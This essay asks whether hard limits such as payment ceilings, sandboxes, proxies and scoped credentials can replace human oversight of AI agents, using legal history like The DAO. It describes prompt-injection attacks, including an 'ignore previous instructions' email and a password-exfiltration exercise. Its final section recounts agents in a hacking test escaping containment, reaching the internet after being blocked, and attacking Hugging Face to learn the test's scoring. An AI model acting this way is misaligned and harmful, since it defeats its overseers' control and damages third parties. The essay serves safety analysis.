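# Can hard architectural constraints replace human oversight of AI agents?

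## What hard constraints and human oversight are

An AI agent is an AI model that works on a task over many steps and acts through software tools, for example by running code, sending messages, moving money or changing records. People who deploy agents can limit the harm they do in two broad ways. They can build limits into the systems around the model, such as a payment service that refuses any transfer above a set sum, or they can have people approve the agent's actions, watch it work, correct it and answer for what it does. Many deployments combine the two.

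The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent partly as a system that pursues goals "with little to no human oversight". On that definition, a closely supervised agent is barely an agent, which is why people ask what could replace the supervisor.

### How an agent works

A language model on its own only produces text. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) that a model becomes an agent when it runs in a loop where it "plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats" until it finishes or needs to ask somebody. Anthropic lists four components of an agent: the model, the tools, the environment (where the agent runs and which files and systems it can reach) and the harness. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) uses "harness" to mean the software and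 configuration through which a model receives information, proposes actions and produces effects outside itself.

To act, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies the details it needs. The harness then either carries out the call or does not. It also typically manages the credentials, meaning the passwords, keys and tokens that identify the agent to services such as a bank or a mail server. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) describes the model as proposing an action and the harness as determining the conditions under which that action changes anything. The damage an agent can do therefore depends only partly on how capable the model is. Zhu and Cai (2026) point out in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that a strong model may have no authority to act, while a weak one may hold broad credentials.

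The invoice agent is an invented example. A small firm lets it read the firm's email, match supplier invoices to purchase orders, and pay suppliers on a list up to 5,000 euros per payment. Its four tools read the inbox, send replies, look up orders and submit payments to the bank. The firm's bookkeeper keeps the supplier list, which includes each supplier's bank account number, and the agent has no tool for editing it.

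An invoice for 1,840 euros arrives by email. The harness passes the email to the model, which calls the order lookup and finds that the quantities and prices agree. The model then writes a payment call with the supplier, the account and the amount, and the harness attaches the bank credential and sends it. The bank's confirmation comes back as text, and the model moves on to the next email. Deciding whether an invoice matches an order takes judgement, which the model supplies here, while checking an account number against a list or an amount against a ceiling takes a few lines of ordinary code.

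The inbox is the weak point because anyone can write to it. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that an agent will read, to take over its behaviour. Anthropic gives the example of an email that tells the agent to ignore its previous instructions and forward the last ten messages to a stranger. An attacker targeting the invoice agent might use white text on a white page to tell it that a supplier has changed banks.

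Bhattarai and Vu (2026) argue in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* that a model can fall for this because the owner's instructions and the attacker's text reach it in a single stream, and the markers showing who is speaking are themselves text that an attacker can copy. They conclude that training can make successful attacks less frequent but can never guarantee that the model keeps commands and data apart. Their proof is only a sketch, and it shows that a successful forgery exists but not how hard it would be to find, though even that is a concern for someone guarding a bank account.

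### The test for a hard constraint

One question separates a hard constraint from everything else: would the limit still hold if the agent actively tried to do the forbidden thing?

Writing "never pay more than 5,000 euros" into the agent's instructions does not create a hard constraint, because the model can still output a call to pay 8,000. Extra training against overpayment and a second AI model that screens payments are not hard constraints either, because some text might still cause either model to allow an overpayment. These model-level safeguards make bad actions less likely but not impossible. A limit in the payment service, where the agent can't change it, is a hard constraint because the service refuses any payment above 5,000 euros, regardless of the model's output or any attempt to manipulate it. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) describes this property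 as enforcement "agnostic to the agent's cooperation, prompt, or model weights".

Model-level safeguards can be very effective. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that on a benchmark of prompt injection, attacks on its model Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5 to 6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses. But it also describes a February 2026 exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a malicious prompt into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Among routine set-up steps, the prompt asked the agent to read a file of passwords and send the contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The request didn't look suspicious because it came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits in the environment would have prevented this, either by blocking the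 outgoing connection or by keeping the password file out of the agent's reach.

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) directly compares a monitor outside the model with a model-level defence, using two small open models and 156 attack episodes for each defence. The monitor allowed only calls that fit the user's task. The models proposed the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of episodes, and the monitor let through 1.3% and 7.7%. The model-level defence, which labelled untrusted text and added an AI detector, reduced the models' obedience to the attacker to 12% and 0%, so it did better than the monitor on the larger model. However, the attacks were fixed in advance, so the test doesn't show how well the detector would work against a persistent attacker. The monitor's decisions depend on its rules, so it would refuse the same calls even if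 the attacker fully controlled the model.

A check that sits outside the model can still be weak. The same researchers took 33 working variants of their attacks and counted how many each kind of monitor would let through on its own. A plain list of permitted tools let through 27. Simple checks on the details of each call let through 18, more careful ones 6, and the monitor tied to the task 1. Some variants relied on small tricks, such as an address that ends like an approved one. A check that accepts such an address is not a hard constraint against sending data there, even if it was intended as one.

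Even a flawless constraint prevents only the actions it forbids. Bhattarai and Vu propose a gate with a finite list of action types. The model picks one and fills in the details, an ordinary program returns "allow" or "deny", and a trusted component carries out what the program allows. If the program is correct and every action has to pass through it, no model output can cause a denied action. They call this authorisation security and distinguish it from overall safety, since someone with permission to send email can still send a harmful one. The invoice agent could likewise pay a listed supplier 4,900 euros for goods nobody ordered, because the payment would pass both the list and the ceiling.

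### Forms of human oversight

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines human oversight as the mechanisms people use to monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. These are quite different jobs, distinguished mostly by when they happen.

People make some of the decisions before the agent starts. The bookkeeper chooses the approved suppliers and sets the payment limit. In Anthropic's apps, users choose which tools to turn on and whether each kind of action is always allowed, needs approval, or is blocked.

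A "human in the loop" usually means that a person must approve an action before it happens. Approval can apply to single actions or to a whole plan. Anthropic added a mode to Claude Code in which the user reviews and edits the intended steps at the start, because people had begun to tune out repeated prompts. An organisation can also require approval only in certain cases. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites Singapore's governance framework for agents, which names four triggers: high stakes, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and boundaries the user has set.

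A person can instead watch while the agent works and step in when something looks wrong. The European Union's AI Act requires that systems it classes as high-risk allow this, including with a "stop" button. Finally, a person can review the log afterward, reverse what can be reversed and change the limits for next time.

Each of these positions has a weakness. Zhu and Cai observe that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong detail in one step, while a person who sees every step may miss the one that matters among hundreds. If the agent has already done something irreversible by the time it asks, the exchange is "notification rather than control". A bookkeeper who reads the payment log on Friday will spot Tuesday's fraud, but the money may be long gone. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) raises the same concern about emergency stops and rollbacks in general.

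Human oversight and hard constraints overlap. An approval step works only if the payment service holds the money until the bookkeeper clicks, because otherwise the agent could skip the question. That hold is a hard constraint, but the bookkeeper's approval isn't, because an agent could obtain it by describing a bad payment as routine. Stop buttons also need a hard constraint. Casper and colleagues want them outside the agent's reasoning loop, where the agent cannot tamper with them. Effective human oversight of agents therefore requires some hard constraints.

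### What "substitute" can mean

People who say that constraints can replace oversight may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one does little for the others.

- **Fewer approvals for the same safety.** With the list and the ceiling enforced in code, the bookkeeper might approve only invoices above 1,000 euros and let the rest go. Anthropic saw 84% fewer permission prompts after it put Claude Code in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. That figure counts interruptions, and whether safety stayed the same is a separate question.
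- **No people while the agent runs.** The bookkeeper sets the limits, goes home, and reads the log at the end of the month. Anthropic publishes a ready-made isolated set-up for Claude Code precisely so that the agent can run unattended, without approval of each action. People still draw the perimeter and can still look at the results.
- **No people at any stage.** Nobody adds a supplier, raises the ceiling when prices go up, or notices that a rule has stopped making sense. The rules would have to stay as they are for good, or some other machine would have to rewrite them.

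The last claim goes far beyond what advocates of constraints defend. Bhattarai and Vu say that enforcement outside the model is necessary for security, but they call it "one essential layer, not a complete solution". Their gate also enforces a policy it is given, so somebody has to decide what that policy forbids.

### The two positions

The case for constraints begins with the number of actions agents take. As agents take on longer chains of action, Casper and colleagues write, "it becomes impossible for humans to approve each action". Mitchell and colleagues, who favor human oversight, concede that agents take steps faster than their users can meaningfully review them. People also pay less attention as the requests pile up. *Regulating AI Agents* adds that close supervision can defeat the purpose of having an agent, which is that it works by itself.

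Repeated attempts make this worse. If the bookkeeper catches nine bad requests out of ten and a hijacked agent makes 25 independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%. Aljumaily and colleagues got a similar result in a simulation where the reviewer catches 90% of bad requests and never tires. With no monitor behind the reviewer, a compromised model got a severe action through in 92.6% of episodes. They assumed the reviewer's performance, and a real bookkeeper would probably grow suspicious well before the 25th request. But a ceiling in the payment service refuses every request above it, however many times the agent tries.

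Firms use agents to handle situations they can't list in advance. If they could list them all, they could write an ordinary program instead. Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody can list all of an agent's possible action sequences and failures beforehand, because agents are designed to be flexible, and that someone therefore has to judge an agent's actions while it runs. Rule writers, like testers, can't anticipate every case. Zhu and Cai add that a series of permitted steps can produce a forbidden outcome, and that a goal such as making a document accurate generally can't be reduced to a single check.

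Suppose a listed supplier sends a correct invoice for a real order, well under the ceiling, but the bookkeeper knows from a phone call that half the goods arrived broken. The invoice passes every check, but the firm should not pay it. A rule about broken deliveries is easy to write once somebody has thought of the problem, but the next case will involve a different one.

Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) start from the same premise in *Agent-Native Applications* but reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that agents are useful because they handle situations nobody listed at design time, and that an application therefore needs enforced limits that do not depend on the agent's self-restraint. They also keep checkpoints where a person has to decide. Both positions can be right about the weakness they point to. How much the firm loses by removing the bookkeeper then depends on how much of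 the possible harm the rules allow, and on how much of that harm the bookkeeper would have caught at the speed the agent works.

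## The argument that code can govern as law does

In the 1990s, legal scholars were already arguing about whether software could govern people as law does, though the people it restrained then were ordinary internet users. Their question was similar to the one about the bookkeeper: if a program makes a forbidden act impossible, how much is left for judges, officials and supervisors to do?

### Code as a regulator

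*The Law of the Horse* (Lessig, 1999) lists four constraints on what people do: law, which threatens punishment; social norms, which other people enforce through disapproval; markets, which set prices; and architecture, the physical world as people find it or build it. For example, people can't steal what they can't lift, and a highway between two neighbourhoods keeps their residents apart whether or not anyone intended it. Online, software serves as architecture. A site that demands a password shuts out everyone who lacks one. Lessig adds that somebody chose the password rule and could have chosen differently, and that governments can pressure the people who write the code. His book of the same year made the phrase "code is law" famous.

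The constraints also differ in when they act. In the book, Lessig imagines a neighbour's house left empty for the weekend. A burglar faces the law of trespass and the neighbours' anger only after breaking in, while a lock obstructs the break-in itself.

The case for using code to prevent violations, rather than punishing them afterward, is stronger for AI agents than for people. The threat of a fine works on somebody who has money and wants to keep it. The invoice agent has none, so a fine can only reach the firm, which may or may not then restrain the agent. The payment ceiling acts directly on the agent's calls.

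### What changes when rules enforce themselves

Grimmelmann (2005), in *Regulation by Software*, agrees that code regulates but thinks the comparison with architecture understates what code can do. Software, like a wall, works without anyone standing there and prevents an act instead of punishing it. But it can also enforce any rule that a programmer can state precisely, which a wall can't. Grimmelmann imagines a virtual soda machine that checks a customer's whole history and refuses to serve anyone who has ever kicked another machine.

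Governing by code has considerable advantages. A program applies the same rule to every case at almost no cost, and nobody can bribe it or wear it down. Legal rules tend to become less precise as they get more complicated, because officials have to interpret them, but software rules can become extremely complicated and stay precise.

The losses come from the same features. Lawyers distinguish rules, which settle cases in advance ("no payment above 5,000 euros"), from standards, which leave room for judgement ("pay only what is reasonable"). Grimmelmann classes software as an extreme form of rule. It has to allow or refuse an action when someone attempts it, so it can only consider facts that the programmer thought relevant when writing it. A judge can make an exception after hearing about a defendant's unusual circumstances, but a programmer who has second thoughts about a case can only change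 the rule for the next one. An AI model could now apply a standard such as "reasonable", which the software of 2005 could not, but such a check would only be a model-level safeguard.

Grimmelmann also points out that people can ignore the law when they all agree to. If the firm and a supplier both agree to a payment of 5,200 euros, no court will interfere, but the ceiling will still block the payment. Someone then has to find a way round it, which takes time. The supplier may also not know why the money hasn't arrived, since software often rejects a request without giving a usable reason.

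His last worry is that software can fail suddenly. Someone who thinks they have found a legal loophole may wait years to learn whether it works, and a judge can still close it when the case arrives. Someone attacking a program finds out within milliseconds whether the attack worked, and if it did, there is no equivalent of an opposing lawyer to notice that the result is absurd.

Grimmelmann turns these points into a test. Software regulates well where decisions need no discretion, transparency matters little, wrong decisions are easy to work around, and a failure would do tolerable damage. Online auctions meet these conditions well. The bidding rules are simple, buyers and sellers can contact each other to fix a mistake, and a crash at eBay leaves the goods unharmed. Software that restricts the copying of music and films does worse, partly because users have strong reasons to attack it. The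 invoice agent's payment ceiling easily meets the conditions, as long as the bookkeeper can pay the occasional large invoice herself. A program that decided whether a delivery was good enough to pay for would fail the test because that decision requires discretion.

### Constitutional software

The strong modern version of the argument comes from *Constitutional software*, by the Protocol Institute, a research organisation that grew out of a programme with Ethereum Foundation funding. It holds that once machines act faster than people can decide, an organisation regains control by building its authority into technical limits that run at machine speed, not by strengthening oversight. The limits are called constitutional because they would constrain an agent regardless of what the model decides, as a constitution constrains an office regardless of who holds it.

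The models for this are old safety devices such as the railway interlock, the relief valve and the circuit breaker. One of the seven controls in the document is a spending cap that checks the budget before each call the agent makes and rejects the next call when the budget runs out. The document compares the cap to a fuse, which acts before the damage, and contrasts it with a monthly bill. It uses the same test for a hard limit as the one above.

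Despite the rhetoric, people keep a good deal of power in this scheme. The board and the head of security write the limits, pay for them and audit them. The agent must not be able to edit the policy or the kill switch. High-risk actions, such as wiring funds or deleting data, still need a human signature. So the Institute is arguing for removing people from most decisions while the agent runs, but not from every stage.

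The document argues from how the mechanisms work and doesn't compare organisations that use them with organisations that rely on reviewers. But it is fairly candid about the limits of each control. A budget restricts how much an agent does but doesn't check whether any single action is right. Two of the seven controls come from blockchains, and the document concedes that with these, an agent tricked into paying the wrong party makes "a perfectly final, irreversible mistake".

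### The DAO, 2016

Blockchains are a good test of the idea because people have already put large sums under the control of programs that allow no discretion. A blockchain is a ledger shared by many computers, which hold copies of it and check every new transaction against the same rules. No central operator can undo an entry. A smart contract is a program on the ledger that runs exactly as written whenever someone calls it.

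The DAO (for "decentralised autonomous organisation") was an investment fund in the form of a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain. Investors were supposed to use their tokens to choose projects to fund. According to bad.technology's *The DAO Hack*, about 11,000 of them put in 12.7 million ether, Ethereum's currency, then worth about $150 million. The fund never backed a project, according to LexBlog.

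On 17 June 2016 an attacker began to empty The DAO. Buterin (2016), in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re: DAO Vulnerability*, explained the method while the attack was under way. The contract's "split" function let investors move their shares into a new "child" DAO. The attacker called the function, then repeatedly called it again from inside that call. Because the contract sent the ether before it reduced the caller's balance, every nested call paid out on the same holding. The attacker collected about 3.6 million ether, or 60 million dollars.

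Every step was a valid operation under the program's rules. It was a theft because it violated what the investors and programmers had meant the split function to do, and that intent was not part of the program. The contract was supposed to contain a hard constraint against withdrawing more than one's share, but it did not.

The attacker couldn't withdraw the funds immediately, because the rules for a child DAO, which were also code, imposed a delay. The delay worked, and it gave people the time they needed, about a month, to decide what to do.

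A group of friendly hackers known as Robin Hood responded first by attacking the contract themselves, in effect trying to steal the money back, and partly succeeded (Fortune, 2016). Meanwhile, Ethereum's developers and users argued. A week after the attack, Szilágyi (2016) wrote in *DAO Wars* that people disagreed even about whether there was a problem to fix. Three weeks later, Wilcke (2016) wrote in *To fork or not to fork*, on the Ethereum Foundation's blog, that "no decision is the right one" and that neither the foundation nor any other single body could make it. The foundation asked the community what it wanted.

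The proposal was a hard fork, a change to Ethereum's software that would change the outcome. It took effect on 20 July. The central step, which Buterin (2016) called an "irregular state change" in *Hard Fork Completed*, moved about 12 million ether, including what the friendly hackers had rescued, into a recovery contract where investors could exchange their tokens for ether. About 85% of miners, whose computers added transactions to the ledger, adopted the fork. A few days later, Buterin announced in *Onward from the Hard Fork* (2016) that the foundation was committing its resources to the new chain, citing a vote and signs of adoption.

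Some users rejected the fork and kept the old ledger running as Ethereum Classic. Its declaration of independence promised a blockchain "truly free from censorship, fraud or third party interference". The attacker kept the money on that chain, and Fortune put the attacker's share at about 5% of all Ethereum Classic tokens, worth around 7 million dollars. The dissenters also pointed out that some influential supporters of the fork had invested in The DAO and stood to get their own money back.

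People had committed to a system in which nobody could override the program, but when the program went badly wrong, most of them overrode it. They had to improvise the procedure, with no agreed way to decide who got a say or who should stand aside. I think this is a strong argument against limits that nobody has the authority to change.

 It counts for less against an ordinary firm's limits on its agent, because the firm can change its own payment service in an afternoon.

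### What the courts made of it

Courts and regulators never accepted that only the program's rules applied. A year after the attack, the US Securities and Exchange Commission announced a report warning that sales of digital assets by "virtual" organisations still fall under securities law, whatever technology the sellers use (SEC, 2017).

The participants in bZx DAO, a later venture, had organised themselves through smart contracts alone and expected this to protect them from personal liability. After hackers took 55 million dollars, users sued, and the court treated the participants as a general partnership. US law assigns this form by default to people who run a business together without setting up a company, and each partner can owe the full debt. The ruling came on a motion to dismiss, so it allowed the users' case to proceed without deciding who would finally pay.

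The prosecution of Anton and James Peraire-Bueno is harder to interpret. In April 2023 the brothers exploited a bug in software that most of Ethereum's transaction checkers use, lured other traders' bots into a trap, and made about 25 million dollars in 12 seconds. Prosecutors called it wire fraud, while the defence called it a legitimate trading strategy. After three days of deliberation the jury couldn't agree, and the judge declared a mistrial, as Bloomberg Law reported in *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict* (2025).

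On 16 November 2026 the same judge acquitted the brothers, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*. She found no evidence that they had made any material misrepresentation, which the fraud charges required, and noted that no regulated market's rules prohibited what they did. The acquittal is a win for people who say that whatever the code permits is fair play. But the judge reached it by applying a fraud statute, and she said expressly that she wasn't deciding whether the conduct was right or whether it broke some law that prosecutors hadn't charged.

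### The possible and the permitted

In *We Need to Stop Confusing Code for Law*, Reyes, Tosato and Hinkes (2026) summarise their article *Code is NOT Law*, which traces these disputes to a single mistake. They rely on the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who described law as a union of primary and secondary rules. Primary rules, such as those that forbid stealing or require people to pay their debts, impose duties and confer rights. Secondary rules specify how people identify valid primary rules, change them and settle disputes over them.

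They argue that code has nothing like this pedigree. It fixes what people can do and records what they did, but it doesn't establish what anyone ought to do. A program isn't valid law just because it works, any more than a strong lock proves who owns the house. Code has legal force only when law gives it that force. A legislature can attach legal consequences to a technical fact, as recent amendments to US commercial law do for control of certain electronic records. Parties to a contract can also agree that a program's execution counts as performance. Even then, the program can't exercise the judgement that a standard like "good faith" requires.

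They count the Peraire-Bueno mistrial among the harms of confusing code with law. The acquittal weakens that example, since the defendants turned out to have the stronger legal argument on the charges they faced. But the distinction between code and law still holds, because a judge had to decide how the law applied to an act that the software allowed.

Byrne's *In DeFi, code is not law* argues that code, though not law itself, has become one of the sources that shape law, because courts have to respond to systems they can't easily switch off. His example is a French court that excused the people who exploited a bug in the Platypus Finance protocol, although US prosecutors had treated similar conduct as a serious crime.

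Hart's distinction also explains what went wrong with The DAO in the summer of 2016. It had many rules for moving ether but no accepted rules for correcting those rules. Yeung and Galindo (2019) draw on Hart to criticise public blockchains for the same gap, and argue that blockchains need formal internal governance procedures.

For the invoice agent, the ceiling and the supplier list function like primary rules. Somebody must also have the authority to raise the ceiling, add a supplier, and decide who bears the loss if the agent pays a fraudster 4,900 euros. Who bears that loss isn't settled by the fact that the payment service allowed the payment. The Protocol Institute's proposal leaves these powers with the board and the head of security, so it already depends on secondary rules, even though it is mostly about the limits themselves.

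### Does an agent need what the law gives people?

Much of the literature on rule by code is about its effect on the people it governs. Ződi and Bódig (2025), in *IS CODE DESTINED TO SUPERSEDE LAW?*, argue that a rule guides people in the full sense only if they can break it. A golf cart that can't leave its path, an example they take from the legal scholar Roger Brownsword, removes the golfer's choice instead of guiding it. Tien, in *ARCHITECTURAL REGULATION AND THE EVOLUTION OF SOCIAL NORMS*, adds that people may not notice this kind of control, because it shapes their surroundings instead of giving them a rule to think about.

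These objections are much weaker when code governs an AI agent instead of a person. If agents have no moral claims, as the law currently assumes, nobody wrongs the invoice agent by denying it a choice, a hearing or a second chance. Leniency is meant for people who made an honest mistake or faced hard circumstances. A firm can stop an agent halfway through a task on mere suspicion, though it would be grossly unfair to treat an employee that way.

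But a refusal rarely affects only the agent. If a supplier changes banks and the payment service keeps rejecting the new account, the supplier goes unpaid through no fault of its own. It needs someone with the power to act on its complaint. So do the firm's staff, who have work to finish, and a customer whose refund an agent's rules have blocked. Designers can ignore the agent's interests and still build something unfair to these people.

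The sudden failure that worried Grimmelmann is a bigger risk with agents. He had in mind human attackers who used programs to probe other programs. An agent whose call is refused can rephrase it and try again within seconds, and it may do so without any attacker, just to finish its task. A person who finds a gap in the expenses policy may hesitate to use it, but an agent can't be relied on to hesitate.

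### Agents that follow ordinary law

*Law-Following AI* (2025) argues instead that developers should design agents to follow existing law and refuse illegal actions even when their users order them, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. Older proposals of this kind required translating a few laws into code. Current models can read statutes and cases in ordinary language, so an agent could look up the applicable law, reason about it, notice when it changes, and consult a lawyer in hard cases.

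The article contrasts such agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their users and obey the law only when doing so serves those users. A henchman might usually obey the law, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit so that the police don't search the car. The danger is greatest in government, where human officials sometimes refuse unlawful orders but AI henchmen would not. Legal immunities also often shield the state from lawsuits, so the threat of damages does little to restrain it.

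The article proposes that the law impose duties directly on agents without giving them rights. Agents could take some legal risks and would not have to obey every law perfectly. For the most sensitive uses, anyone who wants to deploy an agent would first have to demonstrate that it follows the law. The argument borrows Lessig's idea that people can design digital things to serve the purposes of regulation, but puts the regulation inside the model's own motives.

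A law-following agent avoids Grimmelmann's complaint about rules and standards, because a model can weigh "good faith" or "reasonable care" in unforeseen situations. But it fails the test for a hard constraint, because it stays within the law only if it reads the law correctly and remains disposed to obey it. An attacker could send the invoice agent a forged court order demanding immediate payment to a new account, and an agent that strongly respects the law might be especially quick to comply. The supplier list would block that payment however convincing the order was.

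Ordinary law also leaves many decisions unregulated. If the agent pays in full for a delivery that arrived half broken, it has wasted the firm's money without breaking any law.

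## Isolation: sandboxes, network limits and scoped credentials

The supplier list stops a payment to a forger only if the agent must pay through the service that checks the list. The invoice agent's four tools give it no other way to pay. But suppose the firm adds a fifth tool that lets the agent write and run small programs, to handle the oddly laid out spreadsheets that some suppliers send. The agent can now do anything the computer lets a program do. If the bank key is stored in a file on that computer, a hijacked agent could read the key and contact the bank directly, bypassing both the list and the ceiling.

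Isolation limits what an agent can reach, whatever code it runs. Anthropic describes the goal as capping the "blast radius", the most damage an agent could do with the access it has. The methods are older than AI agents. *Application Sandboxing* (Krzyzanowski, 2020) describes using sandboxes to run games from unknown developers and to study malware.

### Containers and virtual machines

To open a file or send data, a program must make a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the disk, the memory and the network. A sandbox blocks some of those requests or redirects them somewhere harmless.

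In the simplest kind of sandbox, the program runs on the user's ordinary system and the kernel applies extra rules to it. Claude Code can run this way on a developer's own computer. The agent can read files, but it can write only inside the project folder and has no network access by default, so it could not send out the contents of a password file it had read.

A container gives a program its own private view of files and running processes and hides the rest of the machine. Containers still share the host machine's kernel (Willison, 2026). A flaw in that kernel could therefore let a program inside the container take over the whole machine. gVisor reduces this risk by putting a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the container and the real one. Anthropic's claude.ai runs code in gVisor containers on the company's servers and discards the files when the session ends.

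A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. Software called a hypervisor allocates the real hardware and separates the virtual machine from its host, so an agent that takes over the virtual machine's kernel still has to get past the hypervisor. Anthropic chose a virtual machine for Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, because many Cowork users can't judge whether a technical command is safe. Two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms are outside the virtual machine's kernel, so they would keep working even if the agent took full control of the virtual machine.

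All these sandboxes guarantee that the agent can't access what the owner hasn't shared, provided the enforcing software has no flaw that the agent can find and use. That is a much bigger assumption than the one behind the payment ceiling, which only compares two numbers. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of code, and a typical hypervisor has to imitate disks, screens and network cards, with possible mistakes in the code for each.

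A sandbox also doesn't protect whatever the owner shares with the agent. A compromised agent in Cowork could damage everything in the user's chosen folder, so Anthropic lets users share a folder as read-only, or with permission to write but not delete. The bookkeeper could share just one read-only folder of the day's spreadsheets.

Isolation can make human oversight harder. Corporate security teams asked Anthropic why their monitoring software didn't show what Cowork was doing. The virtual machine that confined the agent also blocked the monitoring software. Administrators can collect event logs afterward, but Anthropic concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

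### Outbound network controls

An agent with no network connection can't leak data or attack anyone, but it also can't do tasks that need a connection, such as paying invoices. The usual compromise is to block all outgoing connections except those that pass through a proxy, a program that checks each destination against an allowlist. The proxy must run where the agent can't alter it, and the agent must be unable to bypass it. If both conditions hold and the proxy has no exploitable flaws, data can go only to approved destinations.

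That guarantee turned out to be weaker than Anthropic had assumed. Cowork's allowlist included Anthropic's own service, because the product can't work without it. Outside researchers showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could make Claude upload the user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. Anthropic writes that "the sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated". The proxy let the files through because their destination was on the allowlist.

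The company now treats adding an address to the allowlist as granting access to every function reachable at that address. It fixed this case with a proxy that passes requests to its service only if they carry the session's own token, which an attacker's request would lack.

The invoice agent has the same problem. If the firm lists its mail server, code in the sandbox may be able to send any file to anyone. If it lists the bank, the agent may be able to reach standing orders and currency transfers as well as supplier payments. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2026) advises treating every permitted channel as a possible leak, including the agent's connection to the service that runs its model.

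### Credentials the agent never holds

A bank key works for whoever has it, so the safest place for it is outside the sandbox. Willison describes Deno Sandbox, a product in which programs see only a placeholder. When a program contacts an approved service, a proxy outside the sandbox replaces the placeholder with the real key. The placeholder is useless to an attacker who steals it. But a hijacked agent can still, for as long as it runs, use the real key through the proxy.

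A firm can limit that use by giving the agent a credential that permits less. Cowork keeps the user's own credentials in the host computer's key store and gives the virtual machine a token with reduced permissions for one session. That token can expire or be revoked without locking the user out. CoSAI recommends creating credentials for each task and cancelling them when the task ends. The invoice agent, for example, might get a credential that permits only supplier payments and expires after an hour.

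A scoped key works only if the receiving service checks its limits on every request and nobody can forge a key with broader permissions. Giving the key a short lifetime helps less than it seems to, because an agent can make many payments in an hour.

### What held and what broke at Anthropic

Anthropic's May 2026 account covers two years of running these systems. The standard components, including the hypervisors, gVisor and the filters that restrict requests to the kernel, held. The failures came from software that Anthropic had written around them, including the allowlist proxy.

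Claude Code had a similar problem with its start-up sequence. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, people reported three flaws that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a developer downloaded someone else's project, and Claude Code acted on its settings before asking whether the developer trusted the project. Anthropic fixed all three flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer.

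The company says this is because attackers have tested the standard components for years, while its own additions were new. That is plausible, but the record includes only failures that somebody found and reported, and it ends before the events of that summer.

Isolation can matter even when the user and the agent both mean well. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, a deceived employee had Claude send out a password file. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same. An approval prompt would probably not have helped much, since it would have gone to the deceived employee, whereas blocking the connection doesn't rely on the user noticing the deception.

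After the exercise, staff posted the working prompt in the company's Slack to discuss it. Someone then pointed out that some internal agents read Slack, so staff added a marker to the discussion that would help them notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

### The Hugging Face incident

The best-documented failure of isolation happened at OpenAI in July 2026. According to a technical report by OpenAI, the company was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden text as proof. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability, and it relied on isolated environments to contain the models.

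The agents had no direct internet access but needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use Artifactory, a store of software packages that it ran internally. The store could fetch packages from the internet, and many workloads used the same credential for it. This shared service connected supposedly separate sandboxes to one another and, indirectly, to the outside world.

Agents began leaving notes for one another in the store, and they exploited previously unknown flaws in it to reach the internet. On 9 July one agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to make an outside connection. OpenAI's network controls blocked it, so the agent went through the store instead.

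Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' behaviour for METR, which evaluates AI models, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, mainly to find out how the test was scored. One agent coordinated others by sending them hundreds of assignments.

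The agents used login credentials accidentally exposed online, along with flaws in Hugging Face's systems. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI says they went from running code in one place to having administrator access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. A reviewer who checked the logs once a day could have missed the whole escalation.

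But people at OpenAI had received warnings well before that:

- **Late May.** An internal team saw an agent using an early version of the message board and saw cases of forbidden internet access. The people who later handled the July response did not know how significant this was.
- **27 June.** A monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found the improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.
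- **5 July.** The agents' traffic had crashed the store the night before. Responders discovered that someone had gained administrator control of it, took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the route they knew about.

OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. The next day, agents were back on the internet through the rebuilt store.

Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a concerned customer. OpenAI investigated its own agents only after another internal alert on 19 July, and on 20 July it linked them to the break-in. By then other agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

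OpenAI shut down ExploitGym, rebuilt the affected systems and removed the package store from that research environment. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the internal model that had driven most of the attack. It reports no effect on customer data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a "warning shot". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for the details of the attack and $100 million in computing resources for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

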